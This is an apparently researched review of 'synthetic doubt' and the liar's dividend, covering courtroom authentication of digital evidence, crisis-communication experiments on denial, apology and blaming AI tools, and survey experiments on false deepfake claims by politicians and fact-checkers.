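A false claim can be useful in court even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that a piece of digital evidence might be AI-made. The objection takes almost no effort to raise, but answering it may require the original file, the device, records from a social media company and an expert witness.

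The cost of an examiner can make a small claim not worth pursuing, even when the evidence is real. In a hypothetical case, a tenant has a $10,000 claim that depends on a voicemail from the landlord, who says it was made with AI. If an examiner costs $6,000 and the tenant can't recover that money, hiring one makes sense only if the tenant has at least a 60% chance of winning. A tenant with a 50% chance would do better to give up. Under Rule 901, the tenant could avoid the expense by testifying that they recognize the landlord's voice, but a jury that has heard about voice cloning may want more evidence.

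The problem is harder at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offenses. Witnesses to such crimes may be dead or in hiding, and videos often reach investigators after many people have reposted them. In 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on social media videos of executions. A defendant in such a case could argue that the lack of original files suggests forgery. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

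*Synthetic Doubt* proposes three stages. The party offering a video first explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector must then give a concrete reason to doubt that video, such as inconsistent versions or an unexplained edit; pointing out that AI exists is not enough. The judges order a closer review only if the objector gives such a reason, and the review should be in proportion to the video's importance and the seriousness of the doubt.

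| | What the challenger must show first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule 901 today** | Nothing | The party offering the item makes its usual small showing, and the jury decides |
| **Draft Rule 901(c)** | Enough evidence for a jury to find that AI fabricated the item | The party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic |
| **Proposal for the ICC** | A concrete reason to doubt this item | The judges order a review, and may seek more records, hear experts, give the item less weight or exclude it |

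Defendants at the ICC have a right not to carry any burden of proof. *Synthetic Doubt* argues that its proposal respects this right because defendants would only have to state a reason for their objection, much as they must already give notice of an alibi. This seems right as long as judges keep the requirement light. A defendant who has never seen the original file can hardly say what is wrong with it, so under the proposal judges would consider ordering disclosure before rejecting an objection as too vague.

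### Disputes that end without a ruling

Court records provide little evidence. In October 2026, as OpenAI and Meta warned American courts about deepfakes, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) noted that few cases had been reported. Most lawsuits settle, and many trial judges rule on evidence without publishing an opinion. A party may also drop a genuine recording because defending it would cost too much. The false claim of forgery would then have fully succeeded, but it probably wouldn't appear in any published decision.

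A claim that fails in court may still persuade the public, because jurors have to listen to both sides, while a newspaper reader may see only the headline. The judge's rebuke to Tesla made news around the world, which probably made the deepfake argument embarrassing for the company. But Tesla's later statement that it could admit the recordings were authentic appeared in a footnote to a motion about Musk's deposition, where someone who had heard only that Musk's videos might be deepfakes was unlikely to see it.

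## Crisis-communication experiments on denying, apologizing and shifting blame

Crisis communication is the study of what organizations say when accused of harm. For decades, researchers in the field have run experiments in which they give similar groups the same allegation with different replies and compare what each group thinks of the accused. These experiments can show how an audience would have reacted to a different reply, while news reports and court files show only how the actual reply turned out. Most of the experiments used invented companies and never mentioned AI.

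### Two theories of how to reply

William Benoit's image repair theory, from the 1990s, lists what accused people and organizations say to protect their reputations. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory has a similar list and adds a rule for choosing from it.

| What the reply does | Benoit's list | Coombs's list |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects responsibility | Simple denial; shifting the blame | Denial; attacking the accuser; scapegoating |
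| Reduces responsibility | Claiming provocation, an accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control | Excuse |
| Makes the act or the accused look better | Stressing good qualities; minimizing the harm; comparing the act with worse ones; appealing to a higher purpose; attacking the accuser; compensation | Justification; reminders of past good works; praising stakeholders; presenting the organization as a victim too |
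| Accepts responsibility | Corrective action; confessing and asking forgiveness | Compensation; apology |

According to Coombs, the more responsibility the public is likely to assign to an organization for a crisis, the more the organization should accept. He sorts crises into three groups. In the first, the organization is itself a victim, for example of a false rumor or product tampering. In the second, it caused harm by accident, typically because equipment failed. In the third, it could have prevented the harm, which resulted from an employee's mistake or from managers knowingly breaking the rules. In all three, people hold the organization more responsible if it has a bad reputation or a history of similar crises. Coombs recommends denial only against rumors and unfair accusations, and apology or compensation when the harm was preventable.

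A company that calls genuine evidence AI-made is using simple denial, which appears on both lists. Because a forgery would make the company a victim, it is also claiming to belong in Coombs's first group when it belongs in the third. If it names the supposed forger, it is attacking the accuser as well.

Blaming an AI tool is harder to classify. On Benoit's list, it is a claim of accident or lack of control if the company accepts the tool as its own, and shifting the blame if the company points to a supplier or treats the tool as a separate agent, as Air Canada seemed to do. In Coombs's scheme, it moves the company from the third group to the second, because a technical failure counts as an accident while an employee's error counts as preventable. That distinction is older than generative AI and may not suit it, because a company that lets a chatbot answer customers unchecked could have prevented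 its errors about as easily as those of an untrained clerk.

The rule prescribes how an organization should reply given what it did, but it leaves open whether a guilty company that breaks the rule would avoid the consequences.

### Denying compared with apologizing

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the better reply to an accusation depends on what the person is accused of. They showed 200 business students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter said that, according to people at the applicant's last firm, she had filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). She then either admitted it, apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied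 it and blamed office politics.

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same videos and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found the applicant guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better for her. The columns for unknown guilt come from the first experiment and those for proven guilt from the second.

| Accusation and reply | Integrity, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt proven | Willingness to hire, guilt unknown | Willingness to hire, guilt proven |
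|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, apologized | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Didn't know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Cheated on purpose, apologized | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| Cheated on purpose, denied it | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

When an applicant was accused of cheating and nobody knew the truth, students rated the applicant's integrity at 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology. This is a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). In a pilot study, the accusation alone had lowered rated integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. If those figures also hold for the main experiment, the denial restored about three quarters of the loss and the apology about a fifth.

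Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people judge character. Most people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they take one admitted case as proof of dishonesty. They also assume that competent people sometimes perform badly, so they see one admitted mistake as weak evidence of incompetence and find a promise to do better more persuasive.

This explanation suggests why blaming an AI tool could be attractive. The applicant who confessed to incompetence received the best integrity ratings (top row of the table). A company accused of deliberately misleading customers would want similar ratings, and blaming a drafting program lets it apologize for carelessness instead. On these figures, such an apology helps especially if guilt is later proven, when the applicant who had apologized for ignorance had an integrity rating of 4.60, against 2.72 for the one who had denied cheating.

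But when guilt was unknown, students rated the applicant who apologized for ignorance as less competent than the one who denied cheating (4.56 compared with 5.62), and they would have given her less responsibility. The accuser in the experiment also decided whether the act was ignorance or cheating, whereas a company that blames a tool has to argue that it acted out of ignorance, to people who know its motive for saying so. The applicant also took all the blame, and Kim and colleagues left apologies that blame something else to later research.

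Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, found a similar advantage for denial when the accused was a company. They asked 282 students at Lund University in Sweden to read news stories about Renergi, a fictional energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. In one version the evidence was weak because investigations were unfinished and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the other, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive, and the story included a still from the footage. Renergi then either confessed and apologized or "strongly denied" the allegations and called them groundless.

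With weak evidence, students rated Renergi's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. With the footage, the ratings were 3.16 and 2.43. The advantage of denying was about 1.1 standard deviations with weak evidence and 0.6 with the footage, though this drop could be due to chance. The footage reduced the advantage more for students' willingness to rely on the company. With weak evidence, willingness was clearly higher after a denial (3.14) than after an apology (2.42), but with the footage the two ratings were too close to tell apart (2.61 and 2.46).

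Among these older experiments, the version with footage is the closest to a false claim that a video is a deepfake, because Renergi rejected what a video seemed to show. It is still a weak test of how people react to video, because the students saw only a single frame and rated the evidence at 4.84 out of 7, which is fairly strong but not conclusive. All the integrity ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, so students distrusted Renergi even after a denial, though less than after a confession.

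Fuoli and colleagues suggest that the denial may have worked partly because Renergi offered no argument, which left readers with nothing to check. If they are right, a company might do worse by adding that the footage was AI-made, since a reporter could then ask for the original file or consult an expert. But a bare denial leaves people wondering where the footage came from, and saying it was AI-made would give them an explanation. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

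Fuoli and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in which apology protected a company's image better than denial did, and two that found no significant difference. These results conflict less than they seem to with the finding that denial works, because most of the experiments were about accidents such as plane crashes or faulty products. A company can hardly deny a plane crash, and people probably see it as a failure of competence, for which Kim and colleagues also found apology better. Experiments on accidents therefore offer little guidance to companies accused of deliberate wrongdoing. One of the experiments also made an uneven comparison, since the apologizing company promised to pay patients' medical bills, while the denial was shorter and less sympathetic.

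Even for deliberate wrongdoing, the advantage of denial may depend on how believable it is. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* used an experiment with 368 people to compare three replies to an organization's ethical failure: apologizing, making excuses and refusing to accept responsibility. Apologizing raised trust because people found it more credible, but it also lowered trust in another way, presumably because it admits guilt. The balance between these effects could easily differ from one scandal to the next.

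An accused company can also decline to comment. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, ran two laboratory studies with participants from two countries and concluded that this is a poor reply to either kind of accusation. It neither disputes guilt, as a denial does, nor promises to do better, as an apology does. This is some evidence against cautiously replying that the company cannot verify a leaked recording. But a company that adds that AI can easily fake recordings at least implicitly disputes its guilt, so it might do better than one that says nothing.

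### When the truth comes out

In these experiments, denial has an advantage before anyone knows the truth. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, argue that experiments which end at that point are misleading. They ran a pilot study and a main experiment about an organization accused of management misconduct. When the organization denied responsibility and was then found responsible, its reputation suffered and people became angrier. The main experiment compared denial with no response and with a reply the researchers call positive action. Once the organization's guilt was established, positive action left it with a clearly better reputation than denial or no response did.

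Silence also did worse than positive action, so the result doesn't show that an exposed lie is worse than saying nothing. In *Crisis communication*, an interview with his publisher, Emerald Publishing, Coombs recommends "stealing thunder", or announcing bad news before somebody else does. He adds that companies with bad reputations, which often have the most bad news to announce, gain less from it.

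In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, after the board found the applicant guilty of cheating, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had denied it (2.72) or apologized (2.63). Lying didn't lower this rating because proof of cheating had already ruined her reputation for honesty. But students were less willing to hire her if she had denied cheating (2.82) than if she had apologized (4.07).

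These ratings give values for B and C in the earlier condition for when a false denial benefits the accused, p < B ÷ (B + C). On willingness to hire, an unexposed denial gained 0.88 points over an apology and an exposed one lost 1.25, so lying has a higher expected rating than apologizing if the chance of exposure is below 0.88 ÷ 2.13, or about 41%. On rated integrity, an unexposed denial gained 1.66 points and an exposed one lost nothing, so lying has the higher expected rating however likely exposure is. The figures combine two groups of students and leave out fines and lawsuits, so they aren't an estimate for any real company. They do show that the result depends heavily on what the accused wants from the audience. Exposure is a greater risk for a company that needs people to keep buying from it than for one that only cares whether they think it honest.

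When the board cleared the applicant of cheating, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied it but only 3.39 if she had apologized. An innocent company should therefore deny the allegation, and it may be able to do so more convincingly than a guilty one. University of Georgia's *Employees may be best defense for misinformation* describes research, led by Yan Jin, on companies under attack from false claims. Explaining why the claim was false helped, and public support from employees helped further. Employees who know that a recording is genuine may refuse to back a company that calls it fake, although a lying company could still get sincere support from employees who believe the denial.

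### Blaming an employee or a supplier

A company that blames its AI tool has admitted that something went wrong, so experiments on blaming others may be more relevant than experiments on denial. Antonetti and Baghi (2019), in *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive*, ran four experiments in which a company in crisis blamed an employee or a supplier. Under some conditions, people thought the company was more ethical when it shifted blame than when it apologized or stayed silent, and they were less inclined to criticize it to others.

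Shifting blame worked only if a credible third party identified who was responsible and the company described the culprit vividly and in detail. If people doubted the company's honesty, the message seemed manipulative and backfired. To create this doubt, the researchers had some participants read a news article about Mintos, a maker of semiconductor products that had fabricated its profits, while others read about a new Volkswagen design. Mintos appears to have been unrelated to the crisis in the experiment. If so, one company's dishonesty can undermine another company's excuse, and each exposed false claim about AI could make later claims less believable, including true ones.

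The need for third-party support makes it harder for a company to lie outright about an AI tool, because the third party would have to be mistaken or complicit. A company that only exaggerates the tool's role in the errors could still get honest support for the true part of its claim.

The need for a vivid culprit is harder to meet when a company blames AI. An employee has a name, a motive and perhaps a record of misconduct. The company can name the language model it used and describe the fault, but that may not give people anyone to be angry with.

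*Who can afford to blame?* (Antonetti and Baghi, 2024) then examined which companies can shift blame successfully. The researchers again ran four experiments and measured whether people intended to buy from the company or speak badly of it. Blaming others was more effective for small companies and for those with a good record of social responsibility. It backfired for large companies unless they were known for such a record. People who were very concerned about the crisis rejected the message whichever company sent it.

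If this holds for AI tools, the excuse should work worst for large technology companies and with the people who care most about the harm. It may work better for a small business whose booking assistant made a mistake, and with customers who were not affected. A company might use the excuse anyway, because unaffected people are usually the majority. But the most concerned people are also more likely to sue, complain to a regulator or call a reporter, and what they learn may change everyone else's mind.

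### Blaming an AI

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) compares algorithms and people most directly. In its experiments, consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after the same kind of error by a person, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so as less responsible. The difference shrank when the algorithm seemed humanlike. This is evidence that blaming a tool can help a company, as long as people believe the explanation and the tool seems like a machine.

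*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about humanlike machines. In the first of its three studies, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labeling photographs of Black people as gorillas or putting high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each point higher that people rated the AI's mind as humanlike, on a 7-point scale, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company 3.0 points less.

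In a second study with 163 participants, Joo varied how humanlike the AI was. Some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. This time, participants rated each party's fault separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed the humanlike AI more, but they didn't blame the company any less. Blame for the other parties tended to rise, though not by enough to rule out chance.

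In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame, this time in a case where an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. They again blamed the AI more and the company less when the AI was humanlike. This evidence is weak because Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The result for the company was p = 0.045, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

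When a study measures blame as shares of a fixed total, the company's share can fall even if nobody is less angry with it. Suppose a customer rates the company's blame at 6 out of 7 and the AI's at 2, which gives shares of 75% and 25%. If a humanlike description raises the AI's blame to 3 and the company's stays at 6, the company's share falls to 67%, but the customer is just as likely as before to cancel a subscription or sign a petition.

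Shares of blame matter when a fixed amount has to be divided, as when a court splits damages between a company and its software supplier, or a board decides how much of a loss to charge to each department. For a company worried about its customers, separate ratings of the company and the AI are a better guide, and Joo found no benefit from a humanlike AI in those ratings. The company also received more blame than the AI throughout.

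This removes most of the conflict with Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi. They measured how people felt about the brand, using ratings that don't have to add up to a fixed total, so their results are best compared with Joo's second study. Neither gives a company that wants to escape blame a reason to present its tool as humanlike. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also compared an algorithm with a person, whereas Joo compared a humanlike AI with an ordinary one. Because Joo had no version in which a person made the error, Joo cannot show whether blaming AI is better for a company than blaming an employee.

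Another experiment with separate ratings also found little sign that blame for an AI replaces blame for people. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) had 501 people identify mushrooms with the help of an AI app, then imagine that its advice had led them to poison a friend. Participants blamed themselves and the app about equally, and the developers somewhat less. Those who blamed the app more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), but how much they blamed the app was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves. If the correlation arose because some people gave everyone high ratings, self-blame should have risen too, so it seems more likely that people treat an app and its makers as parts of one thing. If so, blaming a model is riskier for the AI company that made it than for a business that bought it from someone else.

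*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined how much responsibility people assign to a person who works with an AI. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. The story did not show which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two using sliders from 0 to 100.

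People consistently assigned the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. In the first study, people who imagined being the employee took on 48 points of responsibility with an AI and 41 with a colleague. In the second, outside observers gave the employee about 65 points with an AI, whether the harm was serious or minor, compared with 51 and 54 with a colleague. The effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. They seem to arise partly because people think an AI has little freedom to act otherwise and conclude that the employee was the one with a choice.

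This result may have the same cause as the finding that brands suffer less from an algorithm's error, although the two seem to conflict. In both cases people held the machine less responsible than a human. With the sliders, participants had to assign the rest of the responsibility to the employee, whereas people rating their feelings about a brand didn't have to assign it to anyone. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't measure how responsible participants thought the bank was. If they had, participants might have assigned the rest to the bank instead, for adopting the system or failing to supervise it.

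The result suggests that when a real organization blames an AI, people may ask which employee was using it. That could suit a company willing to sacrifice the employee, and it would leave a junior worker answering for a system that managers chose.

In most of these studies, the researchers stated as fact that an AI was involved. When a company makes that claim itself, it has an obvious motive, and people may not believe it. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025), a company did respond to an AI failure, but it blamed its customers instead of the AI. In the main experiment, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictional airline's chatbot failing. The story blamed either the customers, the airline, the chatbot or its developers, and the airline then said that customers had misused the technology.

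When the airline blamed customers without expressing sympathy, people rated its reputation at 3.96 out of 7 if the news story also blamed customers, and 3.46 if the story blamed somebody else. This fits the finding that shifting blame works better when an independent source agrees. When the airline expressed sympathy, its rating was about 4.3 either way. Sympathy therefore made up for the lack of outside support, which is worrying because a company can easily add it to a false excuse. No group read an apology or saw the airline stay silent, so the experiment cannot show whether blaming customers was better than accepting responsibility.

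### The experiment that is missing

There seems to be no published experiment in which a company calls genuine evidence a deepfake. The nearest experiments involve politicians. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians' false claims of misinformation worked better than apology or silence, and Grohmann and colleagues have since compared a false deepfake claim with an apology. These findings may not apply to companies, which have no party supporters who want to believe them and whose customers can often switch to a competitor without giving up anything they care about.

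In older experiments, admitting deliberate wrongdoing damaged a reputation for honesty more than denying it did, both for an American job applicant and for a Swedish company. The same is likely to be true when the denial mentions AI. Blaming a tool will probably also work better if an outsider confirms the tool's role.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to real crises. Students who have just read about Renergi know nothing else about it, whereas real customers have years of experience with a company and may have heard its excuses before. The students also gave their ratings within minutes and had nothing at stake. Investors, regulators and employees can investigate further, and some will later learn that a journalist has disproved the company's claim.

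When Fuoli and colleagues published their study in 2017, few readers would have wondered whether AI had made the hidden-camera footage. Many would today, even if the company didn't suggest it, so a plain denial may now work better against video than it did then.

To measure what mentioning AI adds to a denial, researchers could show people a genuine recording of a manager admitting to a cover-up and vary only the company's reply. Comparing a plain denial, a claim that a rival forged the recording and a claim that a rival forged it with AI would separate the effects of denying, alleging forgery and mentioning AI. A second experiment could test blaming AI for a company's own error. The company would admit the same error each time but attribute it to an AI tool, an employee or nobody in particular, and participants would rate the company and the tool separately. In both experiments, some participants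 in each group should then learn the truth and give their ratings again a few weeks later, because a denial that works for a day may not help the company much in the long run.

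## Experiments on false deepfake claims

In experiments on false deepfake claims, researchers show people genuine evidence, add a false claim that it is fake, and measure how opinions change. Much of the apparent conflict between the results arises because the experiments compared the claim with different replies. In American experiments, false deepfake claims about video mostly achieved little. In a German experiment, politicians who made such a claim got much better ratings than those who apologized.

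### Five American experiments

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each respondent learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The online supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, lists them as Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin. Some respondents watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript. The researchers cropped out news banners so that opinions about the broadcaster would not affect the answers.

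Some respondents then read a reply the researchers had written for the politician, while others read none. In the informational uncertainty version, the politician said that misinformation was now so common that nobody could "know what's true these days". Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* paraphrases the oppositional rallying version, in which he said his opponents "would say anything to hurt me" but his supporters knew who was on their side.

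The politician called a written story "false and misleading" and a video a deepfake. The text experiments, which produced the clearest results, therefore tested a general claim about misinformation rather than one about AI.

Schiff and colleagues asked respondents whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him, and combined the answers into one support score. In pooled data from four of the studies, appeals to informational uncertainty after a written story raised this score by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and appeals to oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21. In Study 1, about 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he claimed misinformation.

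Schiff and colleagues expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party. The gain was largest there, at 0.28 standard deviations, but there was also a gain of 0.17 among people from the opposing party. The supplement's breakdown of answers shows that these gains were of different kinds. The table gives the share of Study 4 readers who said they would support the politician after a written story.

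| Reader's party | Politician stayed silent | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the politician's | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Independent | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Opposing party | 3% | 6% | 4% |

The claims mostly reduced hostility among readers from the opposing party. The share who strongly rejected supporting the politician fell from 72% to 55% with the informational uncertainty claim and to 59% with the oppositional rallying claim, but in Studies 1 and 5 the claims won him almost no new supporters among these readers. A politician who needs votes would therefore get most of the benefit from his own side, while one who wants to avoid calls to resign might also benefit from weaker opposition.

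Studies 1 and 4 repeated the test with video. Three of the four comparisons with silence showed no clear gain in support. The exception was oppositional rallying in Study 4, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

Deepfake claims about video may still have an effect despite these results. Schiff and colleagues had planned to analyze the two strategies together, because splitting them leaves fewer people in each group. The supplement does this for Study 4, with a support score that omits the question about donating. Together, the two kinds of deepfake claim raised support by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations or so. Informational uncertainty alone raised it by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so its true effect could be zero or nearly as large as in the text experiments.

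### Whether people stop believing the story

A false denial could raise support for a politician by making people doubt the story, or by giving them a reason to forgive him while still believing it. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the false claims had no clear effect on belief in the story. But the researchers asked only whether respondents believed "the story about the politician", and some may have thought the story included his denial.

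In Study 5, respondents instead said whether the politician had "really said" the quoted words. When he stayed silent, only 44% believed he had, even though the quotation was genuine. This fell to 36% when he appealed to informational uncertainty and to 35% when he used oppositional rallying.

Most of the people who stopped believing the story became unsure about it instead of concluding that it was false. The share of people in the middle of the scale rose from 31% to 36% after a claim of informational uncertainty, and the share who actively disbelieved the story rose from 25% to 29%. Oppositional rallying produced a similar pattern. So a false claim can help a politician even if few people fully accept it.

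Changes in belief probably explain only some of the extra support. In Study 2, people who believed the politician's denial were no less likely than others to say they believed the scandal, which would be odd if both answers reflected careful thought. The question's vague wording may be the cause, since people who believed the denial in Study 5, which used a more specific question, were less likely to believe the scandal. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that a politician who attacks a story may seem strong or appear to share voters' distrust of the media. Either impression could raise support without changing anyone's mind about what he said.

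### What mentioning misinformation adds to a plain denial

Study 3 is the only one of these experiments that compares a claim of misinformation with a plain denial. In October 2021, its 2,996 respondents read a story followed by an informational uncertainty claim, a plain denial or an apology. The researchers based the apology on what Murtha had said about his scandal. The table shows how the claim and the denial each changed respondents' answers compared with the apology, in standard deviations.

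| | Claim of misinformation | Plain denial |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the politician | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Belief in the scandal | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Trust in the media | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The claim of misinformation produced significantly more support than the apology did, while the plain denial did not. However, support differed by only 0.06 standard deviations between the two denials, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.167), so these results don't establish that mentioning misinformation makes a denial more effective. The gap in belief was a little clearer, at 0.08, but still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

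Study 3 was too small to settle the matter. Its results are consistent with anything from a slight loss of support (0.02) to a gain of about 0.14, which would be most of the dividend in the other text experiments. The study had about 1,000 people for each reply but needed about 4,000 to reliably detect a true effect of 0.06. Only 41% of the respondents passed both attention checks. People who barely read the reply cannot react to its wording, so the effect on attentive readers could be larger.

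A rough calculation shows how the dividend might divide. Informational uncertainty gained 0.17 over silence in the other studies and 0.06 over a plain denial in Study 3. If the studies are comparable, a plain denial would gain about 0.11 over silence:

0.17 = 0.11 + 0.06

About two-thirds of the benefit would then come from simply denying the story, and mentioning misinformation might add nothing. The calculation combines different groups of people, so these proportions are only rough.

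Even this result is not direct evidence about AI, because the politician in Study 3 complained about misinformation and never mentioned deepfakes. Study 3 also did not test oppositional rallying, so it is unknown what that strategy adds to a plain denial. And the study took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few readers would have thought of AI unprompted.

### The effect of a fact-check

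In Study 2, some readers of the informational uncertainty claim then saw a statement from a supposedly nonpartisan fact-checking organization that there was evidence the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". The claim raised support by 0.08 standard deviations compared with silence when readers didn't see this statement, but left it 0.01 standard deviations below the level for silence when they did. The fact-check therefore seems to have removed the whole gain.

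This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gain of 0.08 was the smallest that informational uncertainty produced in any of the text experiments and was not quite statistically significant, so the fact-check had little to remove. It might not have fully removed a gain of 0.2.

The experiment also tested the fact-check under unusually favorable conditions. Every reader saw it immediately, the politicians were out of office, and none of them responded to it. A sitting politician would probably repeat the denial, and many supporters would never see the correction. Study 2 ended with links to advice on spotting false news and deepfakes, and fewer than 2% of respondents clicked on one.

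Claiming that a story was misinformation did not reduce trust in the media, compared with staying silent, in any of the four studies that tested this. Trust was already low, since only 23% to 33% of people who had seen no such claim said they trusted the media. In Study 3, trust was lower after either kind of denial than after an apology, probably because the politician's apology raised trust by confirming that reporters got the story right.

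### A deepfake claim compared with an apology

Grohmann and colleagues tested deepfake claims about video in early 2024, when generative AI was much better known. They recruited people through German-language social media and a survey website. The 182 participants whose answers they analyzed were mostly students, with an average age of about 30.

Each participant watched a genuine video of an American state politician slurring words and pausing for long stretches, and imagined seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democrat in Connecticut. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. On the scale for fakery, 4 means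 undecided.

| | Leadership ability | Video seems manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan called it a deepfake | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Phelan apologized | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Comey called it a deepfake | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Comey apologized | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim raised ratings of leadership from about 3.0 to 4.2, nearly one standard deviation and about ten times its advantage over an apology in Study 3. The claim also made people more suspicious of the video, although viewers of Comey's clip ended up almost exactly undecided. As in Study 5, a false claim seems to have created doubt more often than firm disbelief.

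Grohmann and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from this doubt. The deepfake claim raised the rating of fakery by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that rating was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points, a sixth of the total effect of 1.22 points.

The other five-sixths may be mostly due to the damage done by confessing. Illness or exhaustion can also cause a slurred speech, but an apology removes any doubt that the speaker was drunk. If confessing did most of the damage, Phelan might have done just as well by saying that he was tired. No group read a plain denial or saw the politician stay silent, so the experiment cannot show whether the deepfake claim worked better than either.

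The estimate of one-sixth is uncertain. Grohmann and colleagues measured suspicion with a single question, and such a rough measure tends to understate this kind of effect. Viewers of Phelan's video were on average undecided about whether it was fake, even after he apologized for what it showed, so some may have misunderstood the question or ignored his statement. But people who already thought well of a politician may have been more willing to call the video fake, which would make the estimate too high.

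Calling the video a deepfake did not lower trust in the media compared with apologizing. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but this may be because people who distrust the media are quicker to suspect a video.

### When somebody else calls a real video fake

Unlike a politician, a fact-checker usually has no obvious motive to call a genuine video fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effects of false fact-checks of a genuine speech. They showed Dutch adults a little-known video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, arguing for joint action on climate change. Some viewers then read a fabricated fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake manipulated by the climate lobby.

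The 788 people who completed the experiment answered questions immediately and again three days later. Some saw the fact-check right after the video, others saw it only three days later, and a control group never saw one. Both versions of the fact-check made the video less credible to people who read them right away, and the effect was still there three days later. Seeing a fact-check only after three days also lowered the video's credibility. Neither version changed people's views on climate policy.

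The deepfake accusation was less believable than the accusation of inaccurate claims, but it damaged the video's credibility about as much. In an early trial of the materials, people rated the credibility of the deepfake accusation 3.30 out of 7 and that of the milder one 4.04. An accusation can apparently make readers wary even if they don't believe it. But the two accusations also blamed different people, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the word "deepfake".

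The size of the immediate effect is somewhat uncertain. Two groups that had seen exactly the same material, and had not yet read any fact-check, differed significantly in how credible they found the video. Chance differences between groups may therefore have made the fact-checks look more or less effective than they were.

The experiment also did not test the liar's dividend in the usual sense. Timmermans wanted people to believe the video, which showed him doing nothing wrong, and the liar was his opponent. The experiment is more relevant to cases where an accused person gets a friendly website or a hired expert to call genuine evidence fake. Viewers would have more reason to examine such a claim if the video were damaging, but the claim would also come from someone who seemed independent.

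One of the experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) comes closer to an accusation of wrongdoing. Americans watched an apparently secret recording of a fictional official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw the actor's real face, and others saw a deepfake with a different face swapped in. Before watching, some people in each group received a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", which was false for those who saw the real version.

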